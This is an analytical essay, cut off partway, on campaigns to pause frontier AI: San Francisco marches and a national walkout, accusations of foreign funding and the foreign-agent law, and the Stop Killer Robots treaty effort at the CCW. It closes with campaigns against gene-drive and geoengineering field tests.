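Stop the AI Race is a San Francisco group led by Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), the group's website demands only that the head of every major AI laboratory promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. This answers the argument that pausing would let competitors get ahead, since no laboratory would have to stop alone, and an executive could make the promise in one sentence. But if even one major laboratory refused, in California or in China, the others could make the promise and still continue development.

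The group also wants an international treaty, covering China, that would temporarily halt the training of more capable models, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety. Most of this is similar to what PauseAI supports.

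On 17 September the group marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices, next to a conference where the heads of both companies were speakers, and then to City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that the marchers called for a pause and a global treaty, and asked employees of both companies to quit. They also wanted the mayor and the city's supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. The city could grant only this last request, and the declaration would do little to restrain OpenAI.

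Max Blair, one of the organisers, had told KTVU, a local television station, that the cause needed "a groundswell of public support". About two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), though Africanews reported "dozens". The group's march on 11 July had drawn about 400 people by one report and more than 200 by another. Much of the drop is probably because the July march was on a Saturday and the September march was on a Thursday morning. Still, the September march came nine days after Jacob Coxon's warning, when volunteers were signing up to PauseAI in record numbers, so online sign-ups alone evidently don't bring people to a march.

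The walkout of 20 October covered far more places. Irreplaceable, which launched in August, asked people to walk out under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and campuses, and about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office. Organisers had announced more than 50 locations beforehand, so the figure of 50 may come from them. The number of places is also a poor measure of attendance, and a national turnout figure is hard to find.

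Stop AI, a separate group known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, listed actions for 14 November. It wants a permanent ban on superintelligence rather than a pause. Its list included Toronto, Montreal and Paris, and its protest was the only one of the three with announced locations outside the United States. It is unclear how many people took part in any of those cities.

### What the partners added

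Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the youth group Voters of Tomorrow and the consumer group Public Citizen. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on extinction risk. Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and extinction comes under the last.

The message changed again as it reached each place:

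- In Denver an organiser asked for a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" for data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.
- In Boston the head of the state teachers' association demanded "educators, not ed-tech", as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported.
- Students at Florida A&M University concentrated on surveillance, and one also spoke about software that rejects job applicants (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*).
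- At Howard University, the demand changed in the reporting. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* gave the aim as a freeze on data centres, although the organisers had asked for a freeze on AI development.

This is vernacularisation within one country. A student in Denver can take a complaint about data centres to a state official who can act on it, whereas she has no obvious person to ask for a treaty. But the resulting demands are very different from a treaty-based pause.

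| Demand | Who could grant it | Effect on frontier training in the United States | Effect on developers abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty-based pause | The United States, China and other governments | Stops it | Stops it in countries that join |
| Conditional promise by company heads | The companies | Stops it only if every major laboratory joins | Same condition |
| National freeze | Congress and the president | Stops it, if "freeze" covers training | None directly |
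| State data-centre moratorium | A state legislature | Pushes new building into other states | None, or more building abroad |

A data-centre moratorium may slow frontier AI, because developers need very large data centres to train larger models. Opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $152 billion in 2025, according to research cited in the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*. These disruptions may have hindered the industry more than any campaign about extinction. But developers may move a delayed project elsewhere, and a moratorium would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

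It also divides the unions. Leaders at the June convention of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called for significant AI regulation. But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) notes that unions also see work for their members in building data centres. An electricians' local and a nurses' union could agree on rules for AI in hospitals much more easily than on a freeze.

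In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable says it intends to build a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028, and have binding federal rules in force by 1 January 2030, including a "legal wall" against AI that endangers humanity. The plan doesn't mention a treaty. Its timetable suits the next presidential election but fits badly with the warnings on the walkout page, where an Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

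Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought about a million people to Central Park in June 1982. But that movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals together, with verification. Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from that movement but not the condition that it be mutual, so the race argument fully applies to its proposal.

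The choice of partners also matters for a treaty, because ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate and so the votes of many Republicans. Hunter Glenn, who helped organise the September march, said AI safety should be a bipartisan issue, but most of the walkout's partners are progressive groups, and one campaigns against immigration enforcement. Data centres are unpopular with voters of both parties, so different partners might have attracted some conservatives.

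### Who made the charge of foreign influence

On 18 May 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The same day, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) named three sources of influence: Chinese state media, a network funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires.

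Republicans in Congress took up the charge. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). In September Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar wrote to the tax authorities, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt groups to oppose American data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Republicans will lose control of congressional committees after the Democrats' victory in November, but the Justice Department and the tax authorities will still answer to President Trump.

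The accusers often conflate evidence about different things. The Chinese government does take an interest in the subject. In June OpenAI said it had banned a cluster of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. According to KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a private firm working for provincial governments probably ran them. OpenAI's investigator, Ben Nimmo, said, "The debate existed already", and saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. His judgement deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed that China had created the opposition.

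Singham sold his technology company in 2017 and moved to Shanghai, and has since put $278 million into a network of non-profits, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers raise alarm over Neville Roy Singham's $278M network spreading CCP propaganda*. The protest group CodePink got $1.33 million. Senator Josh Hawley called CodePink "bought and paid for by Communist China", but the same article says its money came from Singham, not from the Chinese government. CodePink filed an ethics complaint against Hawley. Singham, an American, told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he takes orders from no government or party. His public sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party makes the suspicion understandable, but it doesn't show who decides what his groups do about AI.

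Groups that oppose data centres have also received more than $39 million from foreign donors, according to a report described by Columbia Gorge News. The donors include the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and foundations in Britain and Denmark. Isaac reports in *Foreign Cash is Sabotaging American Data Centers* that the climate group 350.org received $9.5 million in foreign money and the Sierra Club received $2.1 million. Both groups signed a letter in December 2025 calling for a moratorium on new data centres.

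These groups do many other things, so the totals don't show how much went to fighting data centres. Wyss denied involvement. Blackmon, who is hostile to Wyss, concedes in *More Foreign Funding For Data Center Oppo Revealed* that Wyss "might even be technically right", because tax filings record a payment but not the reason for it. That is a fair complaint about disclosure rules, but it doesn't prove what the money was for. A grant from a Danish climate foundation is also not evidence of Chinese influence.

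Some accusations have even less evidence behind them. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor in a giant data centre planned for Utah, claimed that two local organisations were "cells" working for the Chinese government. KERA News reports that the wealthy investors who make such claims can't directly link their opponents to China, and that many of these investors have money in AI.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, checked the main reports and found little beyond ineffective bots, hostile state media and fringe groups funded by Singham. Those groups had helped to block data centres in one or two places. He cites polls showing that voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby in August 2025, but that 71% opposed one by May 2026. A few small groups could hardly have caused such a large change.

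### The charge against AI safety groups

Most of these accusations concern data centres and climate groups, not people who campaign about extinction. But David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused AI safety groups in November 2025, when he called public distrust of AI manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on research tracing much of the groups' money to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

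These donors support AI safety openly, and Tallinn is Estonian, so some of the money is foreign. But nobody has shown that the money serves a foreign government or that it created the public's distrust. Jain's poll suggests that most voters who make AI a priority do so for reasons other than extinction.

A summary published alongside *The Campaign to Kill American AI Runs Through San Francisco* on Garry's List, the investor Garry Tan's website, mentions PauseAI. It describes a "pipeline" from Shanghai money to violence but identifies no payment from Singham to PauseAI. Tan's article also cites a federal grand jury, which shows that prosecutors are investigating something but doesn't establish that the accusation is true. PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, which would be surprisingly little for a group supposedly funded by a $278 million network.

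AI safety groups may find it harder to avoid suspicion of foreign influence as they join broader alliances. Nineteen Republican state attorneys general have asked the Justice Department to investigate more than 150 American groups that took money from climate foundations, according to Fox News' *Republican attorneys general demand DOJ investigate foreign funding*. A campaign about extinction risk from AI that has never taken foreign money could still lose time and donors if the department investigated one of its partners.

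### What the law on foreign agents covers

The attorneys general rely on the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA). Anyone who does political work in the United States "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal must register, unless an exemption applies. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains that a foreign principal can be a private person or organisation as well as a government. Receiving a foreign grant isn't enough without some direction or request. An appeals court said in 1982 that a request in this sense lies between a command and a plea.

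PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation, so it could count as a foreign principal. If it licensed an American chapter that lobbied Congress under its charter, the chapter might have to register as a foreign agent. Wong recommends tight central control over a movement's message, but a prosecutor would look for that kind of control as evidence. PauseAI US has its own leaders and money, so it faces less risk under this law than a chapter would.

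In 1951 the government used the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to prosecute the civil-rights activist W. E. B. Du Bois over a communist-led international petition against nuclear weapons. The judge dismissed the case because prosecutors produced no evidence of concrete Soviet ties. Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War* (2026) describes that case and another in which the Justice Department made an American church register under FARA for bringing foreign worshippers to an anti-abortion march.

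On 16 September 2026, the day before the San Francisco march, the Justice Department issued a public reminder about foreign-agent laws. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* reports that the reminder covered demonstrations held on behalf of a foreign power and mentioned prison terms of up to five years. The department also promised to respect free speech, and there is no sign that it had AI protesters in mind. In 2025 it had said it would limit criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so a prosecution of AI campaigners seems unlikely. Even so, a small volunteer group that thinks it can't afford a lawyer may stop taking calls from London.

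### Industry money by the same standard

The AI industry spends far more on politics than the groups it complains about. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). That is more than 300 times what PauseAI has spent in total. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump.

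These payments are documented, and Leading the Future's aims are not in doubt. Such committees must name their donors, which makes them more open in that respect than many non-profits. But the industry's critics also insinuate more than they can show. Common Dreams suggests that Brockman's gift benefited OpenAI, saying the company received a $200 million Pentagon contract afterwards. The Pentagon announced a contract of that size in June 2025, however, and Brockman appears to have donated later that year.

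The companies also take foreign money. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Investors want a return, and their stakes don't prove that Japan or Abu Dhabi controls OpenAI, just as a Danish grant to a climate group doesn't prove that Denmark controls the group.

### Who might capture the movement

Irreplaceable also has a problem with disclosure. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign pays organisers $2,000 a week and names no donors on its public pages. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and an announcement in August said Irreplaceable originated there. That account is compatible with KQED's report that climate activists and leaders of unions and civil-rights organisations founded it.

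Unions and political parties also pay organisers, and a student's anger can be real even if the organiser is paid. But Irreplaceable calls itself "people-powered", and a nurse who joins because of her job can't tell whether people worried mainly about extinction are funding it. If they are, she might reasonably feel that they had taken over her cause.

PauseAI's critics fear capture by more skilful political operators. Their examples include the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain railway companies. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railways used such regulation to limit competition among themselves, though other historians disagree. AI companies might do the same with licensing, or a foreign power could encourage rules that slowed only American developers.

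A friendly politician seems at least as likely to capture Irreplaceable's movement. A 2028 presidential candidate could offer help with electricity bills, limits on AI in schools and a seat for workers on a federal board. Most of the 18 partners could call that a victory, and Stop the AI Race would have little power to hold out for a pause.

Campaigners reply that anger about AI is growing anyway, so someone will use it whether or not they organise. The polls on data centres support them. PauseAI adds that a non-partisan movement is harder for one side to take over, though the walkout's partners don't look non-partisan. Some people also argue that even a captured regulator might reduce the danger, because a few protected companies would race less than companies in an open market. The critics answer that the protected companies would be richer, more powerful and harder to restrain later.

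Some critics prefer quiet negotiation with officials, which gives outsiders less of a campaign to take over. But politicians may still ask for public support before they act, as Saskia Bricmont did in Brussels. The risk of a takeover is a better reason to write down a precise demand than to avoid organising. Irreplaceable's demand for a "slowdown" isn't precise yet, since a politician could claim to have met it with a treaty, a licensing law or a year's delay to a data centre.

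## Stop Killer Robots: a coalition of 300 organisations and a treaty still not begun

Since its launch in 2013, Stop Killer Robots has asked for a treaty that keeps people in control of weapons. Diplomats could draft such a treaty, unlike the "slowdown" that some American groups call for. More than 100 governments now want one, but they still haven't begun to negotiate it. The coalition is older, larger and better connected than any AI safety campaign, so its record is a useful guide to how far cross-border advocacy can get when powerful states want to keep a technology.

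An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Once a person switches it on, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones aren't autonomous, because a remote operator still decides when to fire, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all.

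### The landmine model

Some of the founders of Stop Killer Robots had helped to ban a weapon before. Six organisations set up the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and took their case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols to restrict or ban particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, and in 1996 its members agreed only on weak limits on landmines. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and they agreed on a treaty text within a year. The landmine campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. In 2008 another group of governments used much the same approach to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives.

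Williams then helped found Stop Killer Robots, which formed in October 2012 and launched the following April. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had also worked on landmines. Both knew the diplomats and the procedures, and governments held their first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, only a year after the launch.

Wareham told a CCW meeting in 2018 that the coalition had 87 organisations in 49 countries (Human Rights Watch, *Statement on the Way Forward*, 2018). Stop Killer Robots now claims more than 300 in over 70 countries. The average number of members per country has risen from about two to about four, so much of the growth probably came in countries where it already had a member.

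### Who decides and who adapts

A steering committee of nine organisations leads the coalition. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International sit on it with smaller specialists such as Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, and SEHLAC, a Latin American network. Members campaign for a common policy of prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restricting the rest.

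Stop Killer Robots gives national campaigners material they can adapt. The website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* has separate pages on race, gender, young people, the armed forces and tech workers, so a feminist group and a group of software engineers can make the same demand for different reasons. Members can also use a shared petition, advice on lobbying politicians, and a pledge that more than 150 parliamentarians have signed.

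The coalition's research arm records each government's position on a treaty. A campaigner in Lima or Manila can look up what her foreign ministry said in Geneva and ask the ministry why it hasn't acted on that statement. Keck and Sikkink call this tactic accountability politics, and a small national group can use it without money or a crowd.

The coalition's petition has a little over 20,000 signatures, which is tiny for a coalition of its size and age and less than a third of the number on the Superintelligence Statement's own counter. The coalition's influence seems to come from expertise and access to diplomats. This suits the CCW, where campaigners can attend and speak at many of the meetings, but the coalition can't threaten a reluctant government with many angry voters.

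### Britain and the Caribbean

British campaigners, including UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the United Nations, face a government that has advanced armed forces and doesn't want a treaty. After talks in Geneva in April 2018, the government rejected a ban in its reply to a joint letter from campaigners. It later told the CCW that it was not prepared to move to negotiations.

Around the time of the 2021 review conference, the British campaign wrote to the government again. In its coverage, UNA-UK quoted a warning that small autonomous weapons might cost $5 to $10 each, which would be "like selling nuclear weapons in Tesco", the supermarket chain. The price of one F-35 fighter would buy 20 million of them. This argument appeals more to British self-interest than to law. Britain has spent heavily on a few sophisticated aircraft and ships, and would lose some of the advantage they give it if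 any armed group could afford a swarm. But the same warning could lead a defence minister to buy swarms first.

Most Caribbean governments have small armed forces or none, so campaigners sought their votes and diplomatic support rather than asking them to give up a weapon. In September 2023 Stop Killer Robots organised a conference, *The Human Impacts of Autonomous Weapons*, with the Caribbean Community's agency for crime and security, the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago, and SGI, a Buddhist organisation. SGI's *Adoption of UN Resolution Marks a Historic Milestone* reports that 15 states endorsed a declaration there.

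The choice of hosts changed who heard the message. In a region with serious gang violence, officials who deal with smuggled guns have reason to worry about cheap weapons that need no operator. They might have had little interest in how armies should choose targets. An earlier conference in Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, produced a similar statement that more than 30 countries supported.

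SGI presents these meetings as part of the build-up to the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, which passed later in 2023. That is plausible, though SGI helped to organise one of the meetings. Fifteen votes matter a lot in the General Assembly, where Barbados has the same vote as the United States, but they can't overcome a single objection in the CCW, which several Caribbean states haven't joined.

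### From the laws of war to "digital dehumanisation"

In its early years the campaign argued mainly from the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published a month after the coalition formed, argued that fully autonomous weapons could not make such judgements and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for their mistakes.

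Human Rights Watch (2015) called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, through a new CCW protocol against developing, producing or using them. It also wanted governments to consider the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a weapon, this clause still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". The clause let campaigners raise a moral objection in a legal forum.

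Later texts put the moral objection first. Stop Killer Robots now defines "digital dehumanisation" as reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions that harm them. On this view, a weapon that kills someone because she matches a pattern wrongs her even if the pattern is accurate. The coalition's website links the idea to police robots, smart homes and targeted advertising as well as war.

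Benford and Snow call this frame extension, in which a movement widens its frame to cover issues that matter to possible allies. It gives groups that work on racism or digital rights a reason to join a disarmament campaign. But the campaign now describes a much wider problem than its proposed treaty would address. A treaty on weapons would not stop a welfare office from cutting off a claimant because of a faulty score.

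The newer frame, dignity, may have helped recruit members, but it hasn't had much effect on the diplomatic text, which governments still built around the laws of war. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition complained that government experts had not addressed weapons that target people. It also feared that their focus on compliance with existing law would push aside the broader principle of human control.

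Appeals to the public conscience also depend on what people are told about the weapons. In a 2016 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to support autonomous weapons when told that the weapons protected American troops or that other countries were developing them. Opposition in general polls may therefore weaken once a government argues that other countries are building these weapons.

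### Rosert and Sauer's critique

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), by the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, is the best-known criticism of the campaign's strategy. It argues that the campaign copied too much from the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers.

A treaty can name a landmine or a laser because each is an object, but autonomy is a function that engineers can build into a drone, a tank, a submarine or a missile battery, sometimes by changing only the software. An inspector might not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether an operator has to press a button before it fires.

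The harm is also less definite. Campaigners could show what a mine had done to a child's leg, and anyone can imagine being blinded. When Stop Killer Robots began, it had to describe injuries from weapons that armies had hardly used. Armies also expect much more from autonomous weapons than they did from mines or blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons can react faster than a person and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and they let an army risk fewer soldiers.

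Rosert and Sauer think the argument about civilians is risky too, because it depends on what machines can't yet do. If engineers built a weapon that distinguished civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, much of the legal case would no longer hold. They recommend asking for rules on human control instead of a ban on a class of weapon, and relying more on the argument from human dignity, which they also defended in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

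Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made the dignity argument before the 2026 conference. She told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS as *Killer robots* (2026), that letting an algorithm decide who dies was "not something that you can fix with better technology". This argument still applies if the weapons improve, but someone who puts dignity first would have to forbid an autonomous weapon even if it killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battle. Many governments, and many civilians living near the fighting, would not accept the extra deaths.

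In practice, the campaign has moved towards much of this advice. In 2018 it still described its purpose as a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It now wants some autonomous weapons banned and others regulated, with human control as the test. The ICRC, which isn't a member, takes a similar position. According to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, the ICRC accepts the anti-missile systems that warships have used for decades, because they operate far from civilians. Nobody has shown that Rosert and Sauer caused the campaign's change, and CCW diplomats were making similar points.

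The critique looks right about military value, since the war in Ukraine has made armies keener on autonomy. Definition has proved a less serious problem than it suggested, because by September 2026 government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without listing every machine it would cover.

Campaigners can also now point to people killed by drones, though not clearly by autonomous ones. The UN says drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but KPBS describes weapons that people still control remotely, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have directly prevented those deaths. The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have been deployed in some conflicts, but not yet widely.

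### How one state can block the rest

In the CCW, consensus means that no member formally objects. If one member does, the other 127 can't outvote it, so they have to find wording it will accept or end without an agreement. The rule also protects quieter opponents, because a government that shares Russia's doubts can say it has an open mind if Russia is certain to object.

A serious argument for consensus is that a treaty matters most if it binds the states that have the weapon, and they are more likely to take part if nobody can outvote them. The CCW banned blinding lasers by consensus, but few armies badly wanted them. The convention hasn't restricted another type of weapon since it set weak limits on mines in 1996, although it added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

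Talks on autonomous weapons have advanced through small changes in wording and have not yet led to treaty negotiations. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel prevented a majority from opening negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Members agreed instead to spend ten days in 2022 elaborating "possible measures". From 2024 the experts had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument". They finished in September 2026 with a text that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called "significantly watered down". RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

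The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so campaigners and supportive governments have used it to show how few states object. Its disarmament committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | What the resolution sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to all states |
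| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The number of states voting in favour has hardly changed, but the resolutions they support have made increasingly strong requests. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) show how the wording developed. The resolutions don't oblige anyone to act. An "instrument" need not be legally binding, so the 163 votes in October 2026 can't be counted as votes for a treaty.

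### Five days in Geneva

The coalition went into the CCW's review conference on 16 November with a request made jointly with Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

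On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda. Its procedural objections also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference's president over the exclusion of states that hadn't joined the convention.

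Talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Russia had insisted on removing any mention of negotiating a binding treaty, and members settled on "elaborate" instead of "negotiate". Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that the 128 members had agreed to open formal negotiations, but the objectors had kept "negotiate" out of the text.

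Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. She has a point, because "an instrument" is more definite than the "possible measures" of 2021. But the experts must again work by consensus, so the states that weakened this mandate can also weaken or block whatever it produces in 2028.

Nicole van Rooijen, the coalition's executive director, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The coalition complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference failed by the standard the coalition had set in August, when it wrote that nothing less than negotiating a binding instrument would be acceptable in 2026.

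### Which states objected

Reports agree that Russia and the United States opposed a commitment to binding rules, but differ on who else did. Clubic summarises one of the fullest accounts, from the French newspaper *Le Monde*. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* both summarise another, from *The Guardian*.

| State | What it reportedly did | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
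| Russia | Led the opposition and delayed the talks | Strong |
| United States | Opposed binding rules but looked for a compromise text | Strong on its opposition; one newspaper for the rest |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules | Strong; it also voted against October's resolution |
| South Korea | Opposed binding rules | Fairly strong, since Clubic's account and *The Guardian*'s agree |
| India | Opposed binding rules | Clubic only, though it fits India's position in 2021 |
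| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Turkey | Preferred a non-binding agreement | *The Guardian* only |
| China, Iran | Supported a new protocol or were willing to | *The Guardian* only |

None of the countries in the fourth, fifth or sixth row voted against the October resolution, which may only mean that they could accept an instrument whose legal force was unspecified. In 2021 Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* welcomed a promise in Germany's new coalition agreement to act on the issue, but if *The Guardian* is right, a later German government was among those resisting binding law. *The Guardian* also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were willing to, so supporters and opponents may not have been clearly divided.

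China's apparent support may also be only partial. In 2021 it called for a ban on using these weapons, but not on developing them. It is unclear whether its position has changed.

The number of supporters is equally uncertain. Clubic says 95 of the CCW's 128 members backed a treaty, while Cyprus Mail says around 100 countries did. The coalition's figure of 130 includes non-members of the convention and counts any state that has expressed support over the years. All three are well over half of the relevant group, which is why the consensus rule matters.

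### What fourteen years achieved

The campaign helped put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda before most armies had them, and has kept them there. In December 2021 Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law, while Stop Killer Robots counted 68 calls for a legal instrument at the UN. The increase to 130 is large from either figure. The war in Ukraine and general alarm about AI must explain some of it, but nobody has separated their effect from the campaign's.

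The campaign also supplied much of the vocabulary. The advocacy group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013, and governments have argued about versions of the phrase ever since. Some prefer "human judgement", which sounds similar but could allow an officer to make one decision in advance and leave the rest to the machine. Shared language has made drafting possible, but it can also make governments seem closer to agreement than they are.

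There is no sign that the campaign has made a major military power give up an autonomous weapon it wanted. The campaign has far more members, experience and diplomatic access than PauseAI or ControlAI, and it persuaded a large majority of the world's governments, but the states that mattered most still refused to agree.

The coalition has known for years that the CCW might never produce a treaty. In 2021 it said that a process outside the convention looked like the only way forward. *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, in World Politics Review, took the same view. In 2023, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*, Stop Killer Robots told willing states to stop "enduring repeated defeat" there. The coalition returned to the CCW in 2026 because governments choose the forum and had kept the formal talks there.

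The convention itself may offer a way round the consensus rule. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN secretary-general must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. That takes 65 states, and Clubic's figure of 95 is well above that. But a state that speaks in favour of a treaty may not back a move against the United States and Russia. Article 8 also says that such a conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so an objector could claim a veto when the conference came to adopt the protocol.

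The landmine route avoids that problem. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the cluster munitions treaty took. A treaty without the main producers could still cut off some suppliers and make autonomous weapons less respectable. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which suggests that even an established ban is fragile when a member expects to be invaded. An outside process also needs a government willing to host it and anger its allies. The seven countries behind the November proposal are the obvious candidates, but none is known to have offered, as Canada did in 1996.

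## Gene drives and solar geoengineering: campaigns against field tests

In the talks on autonomous weapons, a single government can block all the others. Campaigners against gene drives and solar geoengineering have also struggled to get the UN limits they wanted, but researchers needed to test both technologies outdoors, so opponents could ask someone at the chosen site to refuse the test. A Harvard balloon that was due to fly over northern Sweden in 2021 never took off. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso shut down a malaria project that had just released thousands of modified mosquitoes. Campaigners can claim much more of the credit for stopping the balloon flight than for ending the malaria project.

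### A moratorium that governments never adopted

A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that raises a gene's chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring from the normal 50% to nearly 100%. Over many generations it can spread a trait through a whole wild population, even a trait that leaves females unable to breed.

Scientists hope to use gene drives against the few mosquito species that carry most malaria. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London used one to wipe out a caged population within eight generations, according to TRT World's *Malaria mosquitoes wiped out with genetic tweak in lab trials*. Jim Thomas of ETC Group, an organisation that monitors new technologies, said the power to eradicate species should "sound an alarm". He feared damage to food webs, changes in how diseases behave, and new weapons. The fear about weapons was easier to believe because the American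 military's research agency had invested tens of millions of dollars in gene drives, alongside close to $100 million from the Gates Foundation.

ETC Group and its allies took the issue to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined. They sought a moratorium at its December 2016 meeting in Mexico but didn't get one. The convention's *Synthetic biology* records that governments agreed to keep an expert group working on the subject and to involve Indigenous peoples in it. Thomas was still cheerful afterwards, saying in GMWatch's *Four steps forward one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* that governments "now get it".

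For the next meeting, in Egypt in November 2018, ETC Group's *Synthetic Biology, Genome Editing and Gene Drives* again asked delegates for a moratorium on releases. It also asked for a clear way to protect "free, prior and informed consent". This principle, set out in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, means that people agree beforehand, with full information and without pressure.

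Governments refused the moratorium again but took up the idea of consent. They called on one another to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only under three conditions, which a later document of the Convention on Biological Diversity restates:

- Scientists have assessed the risks of the particular release.
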